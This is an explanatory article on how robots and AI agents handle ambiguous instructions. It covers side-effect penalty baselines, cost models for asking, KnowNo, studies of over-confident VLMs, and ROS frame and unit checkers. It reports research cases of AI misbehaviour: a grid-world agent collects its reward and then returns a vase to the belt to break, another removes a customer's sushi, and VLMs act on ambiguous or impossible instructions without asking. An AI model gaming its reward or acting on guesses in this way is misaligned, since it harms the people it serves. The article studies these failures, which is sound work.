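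No instrument on board was designed to detect a wrong QNH, and the ground-proximity system, working as designed, gave no warning. An alarm went off in the control tower, but the controller passed it on several seconds later in the wrong words, and the crew did not hear the message. The approach lights were also off. The crew did not check the pressure against a second source, which would have exposed the mistake. BEA notes in a safety leaflet that neither the airline nor the manufacturer required this check.

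The crew then flew a second approach with the same wrong setting. Repeating the procedure did not reveal the error because the second attempt started from the same wrong zero point. This time, however, they saw the ground from more than 600 feet, corrected the path and landed safely.

The BEA concluded that people will always make some mistakes when passing on pressure settings, and that the remedy has to include systems and procedures that can cope with them. The runway's usual radio guidance would have avoided the problem, because a wrong altimeter setting does not affect its vertical path.

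### Instructions that refer to an earlier state

Some instructions need a whole situation as their baseline. "Put it back" is clear only if the robot knows which earlier place the speaker means. If a person moved a cup from a cupboard to the table and the robot then moved it to the sink, "back" could mean the table or the cupboard. If the robot never saw the cup in the cupboard, its own records contain only the table.

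"A bit warmer" leaves out both the amount and the baseline. Suppose a room is at 17 °C, the thermostat is set to 20 °C and the heating is on. An agent that takes "a bit" as one degree and counts from the room's temperature will set the thermostat to 18 °C, which leaves the room colder than if the agent had ignored the request. Counting from the thermostat setting gives 21 °C. The person may also not know the heating is on, and may be happy once the room reaches 20 °C.

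The choice of baseline matters more when requests are repeated. If an agent raises the thermostat by one degree and the person says "a bit warmer" again five minutes later, one degree may have been too little, or the room may not have had time to heat up. An agent that adds a degree each time can overshoot by several degrees before the first change takes effect. The size of "a bit" also depends on the task, since one degree is noticeable in a room but makes no difference in an oven.

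A robot may be told to "move the cup and leave the rest as it was", but the rest of the scene can change while it works. If somebody picks up a biscuit, a robot that compares the table with how it looked at the start will find a biscuit missing.

### Three ways to define "no change"

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, studied a mathematical version of this last instruction. Their agents learned by trial and error in small grid worlds. Each agent earned a reward r for its task and lost some of it for disturbing its surroundings:

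total reward = r − β d(s, s′)

Here s is the present state, s′ is the baseline state, d measures how far apart they are, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The researchers compared three baselines.

| Baseline | State used for comparison | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| starting state | the scene when the agent began | the agent stops changes that other people make |
| inaction | the scene if the agent had never acted | the agent undoes its own useful work |
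| stepwise inaction | the scene if the agent had skipped only its last action | the agent gets no penalty for harm that skipping would also cause |

In the test of the starting-state baseline, a conveyor belt carried a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. The agent only had to reach a goal square, and could do so just as quickly without touching the sushi. On a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 the unwanted one, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8, while an agent with the starting-state baseline and either of the paper's two more refined distance measures scored 0. The customer eating the sushi would have changed the scene permanently, so the agent took the dish off the belt. A table-top robot with this baseline could similarly take a biscuit out of somebody's hand.

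The inaction baseline solved the sushi problem, because the customer eats the sushi even if the agent does nothing. It failed in another test, where the agent earned 50 points for taking a vase off the belt before it reached the end and broke. The vase breaks if the agent does nothing, so an intact vase counts as a disturbance at every later step. With several of the distance measures, the agent collected the 50 points and then put the vase back on the belt to break.

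The stepwise baseline avoids both faults. It penalizes the agent once, when the agent removes the vase, and from then on the rescued vase is part of the baseline. Every distance measure did well with this baseline in both tests.

The stepwise inaction baseline, which compares the current state with the one that would exist if the agent had skipped its last action, needs an addition to catch delayed effects. If an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still whole a moment later, and by the time it breaks, it would have broken even if the agent had skipped its latest action. Krakovna and colleagues therefore have the agent predict what would happen from each of the two states if it then did nothing, and compare the results.

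The choice of distance measure matters as well. A simple one is whether the agent can still get back to the baseline state, but that gives the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. The researchers' alternative, relative reachability, averages the loss over all possible states x:

d(s, s′) = average of max(R(s′, x) − R(s, x), 0)

R(s, x) runs from 0 to 1 and measures how easily the agent can get from s to x. Breaking a hundred vases puts more states out of reach than breaking one, so the penalty is larger. In a third test, the agent pushed a box irretrievably into a corner only under the simple measure, and it did so with all three baselines.

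Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed the stepwise baseline in a 2019 reply to the first version of this work, together with a distance measure based on how well the agent could still pursue a range of goals. Krakovna and colleagues tested both in their revised paper and added the longer look-ahead. In another 2019 paper, Rohin Shah and colleagues argued for learning from the starting state, on the assumption that people have already arranged their surroundings the way they like them. That is often true of a kitchen before a robot starts work, but Krakovna and colleagues expect the method to interfere in scenes that other people are changing, as in the sushi test.

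The stepwise baseline has its own drawback for household tasks. Suppose a robot opens a fridge to take out the milk. The look-ahead penalises it for the food that will spoil, but after that the open door is part of the baseline, so the robot gains nothing by closing it. A measure that penalises every change would even count closing the door as a new disturbance. The stepwise baseline gives the robot no incentive to undo an earlier action, whether that means putting the vase back on the belt or closing the fridge.

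These experiments are also far simpler than a real kitchen. The agents had a perfect model of what would happen if they did nothing, whereas a robot would have to predict this. The exact calculation also compares every pair of states, which is impossible outside small grid worlds.

A robot's designer also has to decide what "doing nothing" means. Krakovna and colleagues treat it as having the same effect as switching the agent off for one step. For a car on a winding road, this leads to a crash, so an agent measured against that baseline would not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car. They suggest "follow the road" as a better baseline for the car, but say that such a baseline is hard to define for every task. Switching off a drone in mid-air makes it fall, so hovering would be a more sensible baseline. For an arm holding a full cup, it would be keeping still with the gripper closed.

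## When to assume, say what is assumed, or ask

A robot told to "move the cup 10 to the left" can act on the most likely interpretation, state that interpretation first ("ten centimetres, towards the window") and proceed unless the person objects, or ask and wait for an answer. The best choice depends on how likely that interpretation is to be right and how serious a mistake would be.

### A small cost model

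Let p be the chance that the favoured reading is right, C the cost of a wrong motion, q the cost of a question and s the cost of stating the assumption. If the robot states a wrong reading, the person corrects it in time with probability r. The expected costs are

acting: (1 − p) C

stating: s + (1 − p)(1 − r) C

asking: q

The unit of cost here is one question, so q = 1. Suppose that p = 0.9, s = 0.2 and r = 0.8.

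| Cost of a wrong motion (C) | Acting | Stating | Asking | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (an empty cup on a clear table) | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1 | act |
| 6 (a full cup) | 0.60 | 0.32 | 1 | state |
| 50 (a full cup beside a laptop) | 5.00 | 1.20 | 1 | ask |

If s is less than rq, the robot should act when C is below s/((1 − p)r), which is 2.5 here, and ask when C is above (q − s)/((1 − p)(1 − r)), which is 40. Between those values, it should state its assumption. If the person has turned away and r drops to 0.1, stating is never the best option, and the robot should act when C is below 10 and ask when it is above.

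The agent's statement also has to make clear where the cup will go. "Moving it left" repeats the ambiguity, so the person can't tell whether to correct the agent. The agent could instead say "Moving it towards the window", or give the direction from both viewpoints, as AlloEgo-VLM does.

The model treats all wrong motions as equally bad, but a wrong reading may shift the cup by a few centimetres or push it off the table. A robot may therefore do better to act on a slightly less likely reading that is harmless if wrong. The model also assumes that people answer questions correctly and never "correct" a reading that was right. It leaves out what the robot learns from an answer, which could make later questions unnecessary, and the irritation that repeated questions cause.

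The most serious omission is that the robot can only estimate p. The arithmetic works only if that estimate is calibrated, meaning that the robot is right about 90% of the time when its estimate is 0.9. Suppose C is 50 and the robot estimates p at 0.99. Stating the assumption then seems to have the lowest expected loss, at 0.3. If the robot is right only 60% of the time in such cases, the expected loss from stating is 4.2, more than four times that of asking.

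### Evidence about what the speaker means

An agent has some evidence for p before the person speaks, such as their language, where they are standing and whether the workshop uses inches. The wording of the instruction adds more evidence. To estimate which frame a listener will use, Liu and colleagues asked 130 participants to tell a partner across a table which object to pick up, and sorted 463 spatial phrases by the kind of landmark in each.

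| Landmark | Speaker's viewpoint | Partner's viewpoint | Object's own sides | Compass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the speaker ("on my left") | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| the partner ("on your right") | 4% | 96% | 0% | 0% |
| object with a front ("in front of the car") | 4.5% | 4.5% | 90.5% | 0.5% |
| object without a front ("in front of the cuboid") | 67% | 20% | 12% | 1% |

With the values of q, s and r above, these shares give different thresholds for asking about cars and cuboids. For "left of the car", p is about 0.9, and the robot should ask only if a wrong motion is more than about 42 times as bad as asking a question. For "left of the cuboid", p is 0.67 and the threshold drops to 12 times.

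The rest of the sentence can also help identify the frame. Of 32 longer descriptions that included an object without a front, 23 used the same frame throughout. But a table like this may not apply to another group of speakers. In the American study of instructions for picking up blocks, nearly everyone who stated one person's viewpoint chose the partner's.

The scene can also rule out readings. Steels and Loetzsch (2008), in *Perspective Alignment in Spatial Language*, tested this with two Sony robot dogs. The robots walked around until each could see an orange ball and the other robot. An experimenter then pushed the ball, and one robot described the movement to the other. The robots started with no vocabulary and made up words from random syllables. They raised the scores of the words they had used by 0.05 after each success and lowered them by the same amount after each failure.

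| What the robots could do | Successful descriptions |
|---|---|
| both saw through one camera | about 90% |
| each had its own camera and ignored the other's viewpoint | under 10% |
| each could also work out the other's view | about 90% |
| each could also say whose viewpoint it was using | slightly lower at first, then similar |

In the third setup, no word marked the viewpoint. The hearer tried the description from both positions and kept the version that matched what had happened. In the fourth, the robots developed words for viewpoint, such as one robot's "votozu" for its own and "remibu" for the other's. This gave the robots more words to learn, but the hearer then had to work out the scene from another position far less often.

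Steels and Loetzsch counted a description as successful if it made sense to the hearer, even when the hearer understood it differently from what the speaker meant. In one logged exchange, the speaker meant that the ball moved right, but the hearer understood that it ended up on the right.

The hearer's method works less well for commands. The hearer had seen the ball move, so it could check which viewpoint made the description true. A robot can do the same with "pick up the cup on the left" if only one viewpoint puts a cup there. But "move the cup 10 to the left" describes a movement that hasn't happened yet, and the table usually has room on both sides, so the robot usually can't rule out either viewpoint this way.

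### Learning from corrections

A robot can also keep count of what each person turned out to mean. Suppose it starts with the equivalent of six earlier instructions, four meant from the speaker's viewpoint and two from the robot's, so p for the speaker's viewpoint is 4/6, or 0.67. If a new user then means the robot's left three times in a row, the count becomes four to five, and the robot's left is now favoured with p = 5/9, or 0.56. This preference is still weak, so the robot should keep stating its assumption or asking before any motion where a mistake would be serious.

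Silence is a less reliable signal than a correction. If a robot is right half the time and its user corrects 80% of the mistakes, the robot hears no objection after 60% of its motions. If it counted silence as agreement, it would overestimate p. Demonstrations can also mislead. A person who slides the cup to the correct place shows the robot an endpoint, but two readings can share an endpoint, as in the table of eight readings.

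### KnowNo: asking when more than one option survives

A developer can set an overall success rate and let the robot ask as often as it needs to reach it, instead of estimating p for each instruction. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) does this with a system called KnowNo, which uses a statistical method called conformal prediction. KnowNo handles an instruction in four steps.

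1. A language model reads a text description of the scene and the instruction, and writes four possible actions, labelled A to D. The software adds E, "an option not listed here".
2. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right. Its probabilities for the five letters become the options' scores.
3. The software keeps every option whose score reaches a threshold.
4. If one option is left, the robot carries it out. If several are left, it asks the person to choose.

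The threshold comes from about 400 example instructions with known answers. For each, the software computes 1 minus the score the model gave the right option, so a large value means the model did badly. It sorts these values from smallest to largest and, for a target success rate of 85%, takes the 341st (0.85 × 401, rounded up). If that value is 0.93, the robot keeps every option that scores at least 0.07.

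Suppose the instruction is "put the yellow block next to the green bowl", and the model assigns probabilities of 0.45 to the front of the bowl, 0.30 to the left, 0.20 to the right and 0.05 to the back. The first three are likely enough to remain options, so the robot asks which side is meant.

This works because a new instruction of the same kind as the examples is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the ranking. The right option is therefore kept at least 341 times in 401, or 85% of the time. Ren and colleagues use a slightly stricter threshold, so that the target holds for 99% of the example sets a developer might collect.

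The yellow block example comes from the paper's test of spatial ambiguity, in which a simulated person had an unstated preference for one side of the bowl. Other tests used vague numbers ("a few blocks") and vague names. Each method had 200 trials for each kind of ambiguity. KnowNo stayed closest to the 85% target overall. The other methods missed it by more as the ambiguity grew, and by the most on the spatial instructions.

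In another test, a person asked a two-armed robot to pass a mango without saying which side of the table they were on. Each arm could reach only part of the table, so the robot had to know the person's side to choose an arm. It chose correctly 84% of the time and asked for help 92% of the time. Asking this often is reasonable because every instruction in the test was ambiguous. In both tests, the instruction allowed several sensible endpoints and didn't specify which one was meant. The same problem arises when a speaker doesn't say whose left they mean, though neither test covered that case.

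The guarantee holds only if new instructions come from the same mix of situations as the examples, the text describes the scene correctly, the person answers correctly, and the robot can carry out the chosen action. A robot calibrated with users sitting across the table from it loses the guarantee when users start sitting beside it.

The guarantee is also an average over all instructions. If one instruction in ten contains "left", the robot could get all of those wrong and still reach 85% by following 94.4% of the others correctly. A developer who wants the guarantee to hold for "left" needs separate examples and a separate threshold for it.

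The scores don't have to be good for the guarantee to hold, but poor scores lead to more questions. In a kitchen test, KnowNo asked for help in 67% of cases with the language model PaLM-2L and in 86% with GPT-3.5, which favoured options D and E whatever they contained. A model that confidently reads every "left" as the camera's left would also lead to more questions. If it were wrong in more than 15% of the examples, the threshold would drop to almost zero and the robot would ask nearly every time.

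### Confident guesses

AI models rarely ask for clarification on their own. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) tested six VLMs on 6,069 instructions that a robot should not simply carry out, each paired with a photograph. The models held back only 2.6% of the time when several objects fitted the description, as in "move the wooden block" with several blocks on the table, and 41.3% of the time when the object wasn't there. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 Preview, a model made for planning robot tasks, held back on 16.5% of all instructions.

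GPT-5.4's most common failure, with 964 cases, was picking one plausible target without asking. More reasoning made the model hold back less often, perhaps because it found more ways to make an instruction workable.

Adding a line to the prompt saying that the model could decline to act helped far more. On a sample of 1,000 instructions, it raised Gemini Robotics ER's rate from 18.2% to 90.8% and GPT-5.4 Mini's from 15.4% to 88.3%. So these models can often recognise the problem, but by default they act anyway.

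These figures don't show how well the models decide when to ask. Every instruction in the main tests was unclear, so a robot that always asked a question would have scored 100%. Some of the guesses may also have been harmless. If the blocks are identical, most people won't mind which one the robot moves, so C is close to zero.

*CLEAT* (2026), a paper on training language-model agents to ask for missing details, measures two kinds of mistake, failing to ask about vague instructions and asking about complete ones. Its agent asked for details on 85.6% of vague instructions and chose correctly between asking and answering on 84% of all instructions, vague and complete. Methods that asked about vague instructions equally often could differ substantially on the second measure, because some also questioned complete instructions.

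### Setting the threshold from the costs

*CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) uses a decision rule much like the cost model above. The robot estimates the probabilities that an instruction is clear, ambiguous, impossible or unsafe, then executes, asks or refuses, depending on which has the lowest expected cost. Carrying out an ambiguous instruction costs 5, carrying out an unsafe one costs 20, and asking about a clear one costs 1. If an instruction can only be clear or ambiguous, the robot acts when the probability that it is clear is above 5/6. If it can only be clear or unsafe, the threshold is 18/19. An operator can change the costs without refitting the probabilities. The rule has no option to state an assumption and proceed.

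Derner tested the rule on text alone, using three small models, each with and without a short reasoning step. On household instructions, the average cost per instruction was 0.28 with the rule, compared with 0.83 when the model itself chose whether to execute, ask or refuse. Including the costs in the prompt lowered the average for the model's own choices to 0.57. With the rule, the models carried out none of the 142 unsafe instructions in the tests.

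One drawback of the rule was that it made the models ask too often. They asked about 29% of the household instructions, although only 20% were ambiguous, and carried out 72% of the clear ones, compared with 92% when they chose for themselves.

In an earlier version of the software, a small error in the probabilities could make the robot ask needless questions. The software asked the model ten times which kind of instruction it had received and counted the answers. Even if all ten were "clear", it reserved some probability, fitted on example instructions, for each of the other three kinds. For Claude Haiku 5.5 without reasoning, this left 86% for "clear" and about 4.6% for each of the others. Acting then had an expected loss of 1.29, mostly because of the 4.6% chance of danger, while asking had a loss of 1.00, so the robot would have asked about every clear instruction. Gemma 4 without reasoning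 had the same problem.

Derner addressed this by having the model also rate how ambiguous, impossible and risky each instruction was, then fitting a formula that combined these ratings with the votes. On a set of smart-home instructions, none of them unsafe, this lowered the penalty from 0.49 to 0.13 for one of those two models and to 0.09 for the other.

The final rule needs eleven model calls per decision, which may be too slow when someone is waiting for the robot. Outside the household set, it also wasn't clearly better than a simplified version of KnowNo's method. Its average cost was 0.052 against 0.053 for the simplified method on two new kinds of robot, and 0.120 against 0.105 on the smart-home set. The household ambiguities were about which object to use, so a robot that has to settle frames or units would need its own examples.

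### Questions people can answer

A robot can reduce q by asking less often and by asking better questions. The robot in *Take That for Me* (2025) first tries to work out which object a person means by "that", and asks only if it fails. The system in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) scores each possible behaviour from 0 to 1 by how well it fits the instruction. If several fit, a language model writes one short question that lists the options.

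Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026), in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions*, argue that the question that narrows the options fastest can be a poor choice if people find it hard to answer. Hard questions lead to wrong or hesitant answers, and then to more questions. Their method has a vision-language model list the visible features of the candidate objects, then asks about one that separates the candidates well and is easy for a person to judge.

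By the same reasoning, a robot that is unsure of the reference frame would do better to ask "Towards the window or towards the door?" than "Do you mean my left or yours?" The second question makes the person imagine the robot's position, and the reply "left" would still be ambiguous.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI publishes its intentions in its Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions so that they can use good judgment where the instructions don't settle the matter. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection covers how a model should use conversations, memories and other context to work out what somebody wants. In the cost model, this is guidance on estimating p.

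An earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec also had a guideline to state assumptions and ask clarifying questions when appropriate (Mowshowitz, *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*). In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, but complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they help little with difficult cases. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the revised document, according to *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网.

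Anthropic's equivalent is its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026. Anthropic wants Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. On long tasks, where waiting for a reply would cause a long delay, Claude should look for ways to keep working, such as making its choices clear and easy to reverse. Anthropic adds that pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay just before a destructive action. This guidance is closer to the cost model because the decision depends on C and q as well as on what the person probably meant.

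The two companies agree that a model should look for the intention behind the words. But neither approach gives the developer of a robot arm a number for how many questions are justified to avoid spilling a cup, so someone still has to decide that.

### One published convention or a default for each speaker

A developer can fix the default and publish it, for example "left means the robot's left, and numbers without units are in centimetres". People who know the convention can word their instructions to fit it, as sailors do with port and starboard, and this raises p without the robot having to learn anything. A tester can also check a fixed default once and rely on the result until the software changes.

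The convention does little for people who have never heard of it, and speakers differ in the frames they use. *Perspective-Corrected Spatial Referring Expression Generation* reports a test in which 72 participants had to find objects that a robot described. They were right almost 80% of the time when Liu and colleagues' method chose the frame for each description, and did worse when the robot always used its own viewpoint or always used theirs. This result favours adapting the frame, but nobody had told the participants which viewpoint the robot would use, so it doesn't show how adapting compares with a fixed default that users know. The robot was also the one speaking, and the result may not apply when an agent has to guess what a person means.

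The choice between a fixed default and an adaptive robot therefore depends heavily on how many users know the convention. As an invented example, suppose a fixed default is right 95% of the time for people who know it and 67% of the time for people who don't, while an adaptive robot is right 80% of the time for everybody. The fixed default is then right more often overall if more than about 46% of users know it. This makes a fixed default more likely to suit a factory, which can train all its staff, than a hotel, which can't train its guests.

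Adapting has other risks. Two people may share a robot, so it has to know who is speaking. *Reference-Based Manipulation* found that people also switch reference points within one task, so the frame a person used earlier is weak evidence of the one they are using now. The person may also be adapting to the robot at the same time, so that both over-correct, as Blue did with Orange's "left".

A robot can probably learn a user's units more safely than their reference frame, because a carpenter who works in inches is likely to use them all day, wherever the robot stands. For frames, a fixed and published convention seems better where many trained people share a robot or a wrong motion could have serious consequences. A home robot that makes low-risk, reversible moves for one or two people has more to gain from adapting, provided it tells them whenever its default changes. Otherwise, a user who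 has learned to say "my left" to get the cup in the right place will not know when to stop saying it.

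## Checking frames, units and zero points before and during motion

A fixed convention helps programmers as well as users. Many robots run on ROS (the Robot Operating System), an open-source framework in which separately written components exchange messages. A camera driver from one laboratory can send positions to an arm controller from another, and the arm will go to the wrong place if the two programmers assumed different axes. Open Robotics' *Standard Units of Measure and Coordinate Conventions* sets default units and coordinate conventions for all ROS components.

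### ROS units and axes

ROS software normally gives lengths in metres, angles in radians and temperatures in degrees Celsius. On a robot's body, x points forward, y left and z up, as in the cup example. Camera images use a different convention, and software for drones and other aircraft often uses a third, in which z points down.

| Axes | x | y | z | 10 cm left | 10 cm up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
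| ROS body | forward | left | up | (0, +0.10, 0) | (0, 0, +0.10) |
| ROS camera image | right | down | forward | (−0.10, 0, 0) | (0, −0.10, 0) |
| aircraft body | forward | right | down | (0, −0.10, 0) | (0, 0, −0.10) |

None of these is a mirror image of another, so a test for mirror images would not tell them apart.

ROS maps use x east, y north and z up by default, while aircraft software commonly uses north, east and down. To convert between them, a programmer swaps the first two numbers and changes the sign of the third. A drone that should climb 5 m therefore needs −5 on the down axis, and +5 makes it descend. ROS programmers keep north-east-down values in a separate frame with a name ending in `_ned`, and camera-image values in one ending in `_optical`.

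Headings differ too. ROS counts them anticlockwise from east, and a compass counts clockwise from north, so

compass bearing = 90° − ROS heading

The two agree only at north-east and south-west. A programmer who forgot the conversion and tested a drone pointing north-east would see no error.

Open Robotics allows exceptions to its ROS conventions if programmers justify and document them. A proposed convention for industrial arms defines two frames with similar names. `base_link` is the standard ROS frame, but `base` has to match the manufacturer's controller and doesn't have to follow the usual axis directions. An agent that picks the wrong frame could move a cup in the wrong direction even though both frames are defined correctly.

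### Twelve transforms, 156 conversions

ROS joins a robot's frames in a tree, in which every frame except the top one has a single parent. Programmers declare the transform between each frame and its parent, so the small wheeled robot that Kate and colleagues use as an example, which has 13 frames, needs 12 declared transforms. To convert a position from the depth camera's frame to a wheel's, ROS follows the tree between them and combines the transforms along the way. The 12 declared transforms are therefore enough for all 156 (13 × 12) conversions from one frame to another.

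The tree saves a lot of work, but one wrong transform affects every conversion that passes through it. An error in the link to a frame at the end of a branch affects the 24 conversions to and from that frame. An error in a link that divides the tree into groups of six and seven frames affects 2 × 6 × 7 = 84 conversions.

The direction of a transform is easy to reverse by mistake because of how ROS names it. According to the ROS documentation, the transform that takes the parent frame to the child frame also converts data from the child frame to the parent frame. Suppose a camera sits 30 cm in front of the robot's base and sees a cup 50 cm ahead. The cup is 80 cm from the base, but the reversed transform gives 20 cm.

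Mobile robots also need zero points that last. Open Robotics' *Coordinate Frames for Mobile Platforms* defines two frames for position on the floor. In the `odom` frame, the robot's estimated position changes smoothly but drifts over time. In the `map` frame, it does not drift much but can jump when new sensor data corrects it. "Go forward 10 cm" is safer in `odom`, because a 15 cm correction in `map` halfway through the move would distort the measured distance. "Go back to the door" needs `map`. For height, Open Robotics recommends setting zero at floor level indoors and, where there is no other reference, at the ellipsoid that satellite positioning uses.

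### PhysFrame: inferring each variable's frame

ROS can convert between named frames, but it does not stop a program from adding a position in the camera frame to one in the base frame, and the C++ compiler treats both as plain numbers. Kate and colleagues' PhysFrame analyzes a program without running it and infers which frame each variable belongs to. It records each frame's name, parent, position relative to the parent and axis directions. It gets this information from frame names in the code, calls to ROS functions, constant rotation matrices and the files that start the robot's software.

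PhysFrame then applies a set of rules. For instance, a program can add two positions only if they are in the same frame, and it can apply a camera-to-base transform only to a position in the camera frame. If no assignment of frames satisfies the rules, PhysFrame reports an error.

One such error was in code that connected ROS to ORB-SLAM2, a program that builds maps from camera images. ROS orders its axes forward, left, up, while ORB-SLAM2 orders them right, down, forward. The code had to convert ROS axes to ORB-SLAM2's order, apply the camera's rotation and convert the result back, but the programmer had left out the last step. PhysFrame combined the constant rotations and found that the result was still in ORB-SLAM2's order. With this bug, a point 2 m ahead comes out as (0, 0, 2), which other ROS components read as 2 m up.

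Kate and colleagues ran PhysFrame on 180 ROS projects and checked its 190 reports by hand.

| Problem reported | Reports | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| missing frame name | 108 | 92 |
| parent and child reversed in a transform's name | 33 | 29 |
| incorrect transform | 17 | 8 |
| missing child frame name | 12 | 8 |
| frames in the wrong order, in a loop or with two parents | 12 | 12 |
| sensor with no offset or rotation from another part | 6 | 3 |
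| transform from a frame to itself | 2 | 2 |
| total | 190 | 154 |

The overall accuracy of 81% comes mostly from reports of missing and misleading names. These can cause problems when someone reuses the code, but the robot may work well until then. Mistakes like the one in the ORB-SLAM2 code are classed as "incorrect transform", and more than half of the reports in that category were false alarms.

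The researchers sent 52 of the correct reports to developers of recently active projects and received replies to 18. Developers fixed or acknowledged 15 of the problems, none of which was an incorrect transform. They declined to act on the other three, for example because they no longer maintained the software.

PhysFrame can also report an error in a correct program. If someone mounts a camera at a right angle to the robot's body, the code contains a quarter turn that looks just like a change in the order of the axes. Kate and colleagues expect that a checker could avoid both missed errors and false alarms if programmers declared each variable's frame themselves.

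### Phriky and Phys: finding clashing units

Kate, Ore and colleagues (2018), in *phys*, give an example of a unit error in one line of robot code:

`err_d = sqrt(err_x * err_x + err_y + err_y)`

The line should calculate a straight-line distance, but the programmer typed a plus sign where the last multiplication sign belonged. With errors of 3 m in x and 4 m in y, it gives 4.1 m instead of 5 m. If the error in y is 2 m, the answer is correct because 2 + 2 equals 2 × 2. A unit checker finds the mistake for any values because the line adds metres to square metres.

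Ore, Detweiler and Elbaum (2017), in *Lightweight Detection of Physical Unit Inconsistencies without Program Annotations*, built a checker of this kind called Phriky. They spent three or four days listing the units of 246 quantities in shared ROS libraries. Phriky follows those units through a program's calculations and reports any sum, comparison or assignment where they don't match. They ran it on 934,124 lines of code from 213 systems. Of its reports, 40 of 46 (87%) were correct when all the units involved were known, and 64 of 171 (37%) were correct when some were unknown.

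A correct report did not always mean that the robot misbehaved. Of the 40 correct reports, 33 involved a variable that held more than one unit, which can be untidy but harmless. Ore and colleagues showed eight examples to ten people from robotics laboratories. They judged the code problematic in 56% of their answers and not problematic in 10%, and answered "maybe" in the rest.

Phys, the successor to Phriky, also uses variable names as clues. A name containing "speed" probably means metres per second, and Phys combines that clue with how the program uses the variable. Kate, Ore and colleagues report in *Phys* that the tool found units for 783 variables in 30 files, compared with Phriky's 302. They also found a program that used a robot's speed along the ground to set how fast its wheels turned. With wheels of 10 cm radius, 1 m/s requires 10 radians per second, so a command of 1 makes the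 robot ten times too slow. The wheels still turn the right way, so an engineer could spend a long time adjusting the motors without finding the error.

On another 60 files, 156 of Phys's 190 reports were correct, compared with 75 of 78 for Phriky. This comparison is biased towards Phys because the researchers chose only files in which Phys had already reported something. In the first 30 files, which they picked at random, the difference was smaller, with 54 correct reports from Phys and 43 from Phriky.

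However, Phys has a serious limitation for physical instructions. It treats centimetres and metres as the same unit because both measure length. It would also have missed the mistake in Mars Climate Orbiter's thruster data, since pound-force seconds and newton-seconds both measure impulse.

### Checking units and frames together

*SA4U* (Taylor, Wang and colleagues, 2022) presents a checker for drone software that gives each variable a type consisting of a unit and a frame. It distinguishes centimetres from metres. To infer the types, the checker flies the drone in a simulator and compares the program's variables with quantities whose units are known. If a variable is always about 100 times the altitude in metres, it is probably an altitude in centimetres.

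A known bug in ArduPilot, a widely used drone program, shows why units need checking. The program subtracted metres from centimetres when predicting the distance to an obstacle. If a drone is 5 m above an obstacle and approaches it at 2 m/s, the gap after two seconds is 1 m, but the faulty line calculates (500 − 4)/100, or 4.96 m.

SA4U found 14 previously unknown bugs in the drone programs ArduPilot and PX4, none of which Phys found. Thirteen of the bugs involved frames. In one, ArduPilot accepted the angle to an obstacle without checking whether the sender had measured it from the front of the drone or from the front of a sensor. SA4U's false alarm rate was fairly high, with 12 of its 32 reports wrong in five randomly chosen files.

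Programmers can prevent many of these errors by declaring units as they write. The language F# has units built in, and the library boost::units adds them to C++. The compiler then rejects code that adds metres to seconds. A programmer could also declare separate types for positions and changes of position, so that a "move by" command would not accept a "go to" value. But somebody has to label all the variables. Of the 213 systems that Ore and colleagues examined, three used boost::units and none used a language with built-in units.

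### Checking code written by language models

Yuan, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Democratizing Robot-Use Agents*, counted geometry errors in the calculations that models wrote and ran while controlling simulated robots. Earlier Qwen models reversed a transform or mixed up rotation conventions in 47% to 82% of their calculations. The rate was 8.2% for Qwen3.8-Flash, 1.5% for DeepSeek, 0.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-6.1 Sol.

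Rotation conventions are easy to mix up because software often stores a rotation as four numbers, called a quaternion, and different programs put the numbers in different orders. For example, (1, 0, 0, 0) means no rotation in one order but half a turn about the x axis in another, which could turn a gripper upside down.

Even a low error rate matters in a long task. If a task needed 100 calculations, each with an independent 0.7% chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 50%. The agent might notice and correct some errors, but many geometry errors produce no warning. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) tested models on writing simulations of mechanical systems. On average, the eight best open-weight models wrote simulations that failed to run in 9.9% of tasks, and simulations that ran but contained a physical or geometric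 error in 17.1%.

Researchers have started building checkers for model-written code. Chen and Wan (2025), in *An LLM-powered Natural-to-Robotic Language Translation Framework with Correctness Guarantees*, have the model write in a restricted Robot Skill Language so that software can verify the program and return its errors to the model. *Utilizing LLMs for Industrial Process Automation* (2025) describes a validator for changes that a model makes to programs in RAPID, a language for industrial robots. The validator checks the position, speed, tool and work object in each instruction. The last two matter most here because the tool determines which point of the robot has to reach the target, and the work object determines the frame for the target's coordinates.

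### Two consistent programs for one command

Even if a programmer labels every variable and the checker has no faults, two agents can write different programs when the person across the table says "move the cup 10 to the left".

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| type of the 10 cm shift | metres, speaker's frame | metres, robot's base frame |
| value of the shift | (0, +0.10) | (0, +0.10) |
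| shift in the base frame | (0, −0.10) | (0, +0.10) |
| cup ends at | y = +0.10 | y = +0.30 |

Program A rotates the shift before adding it to the cup's position. Program B doesn't need to, because its shift is already in the base frame. Both programs pass because each adds metres to metres in the same frame. The only difference is the frame label on the shift, which the agent chose when it interpreted "left".

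The same applies to units and zero points. An agent that labels the number as inches correctly converts it to 0.254 m, whether or not the speaker meant inches. A program written for any of the eight readings of this command would pass the type checker. The checker can prove that a program follows its labels, but the instruction contains too little information to verify that the labels match what the speaker meant.

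### Readback and preview

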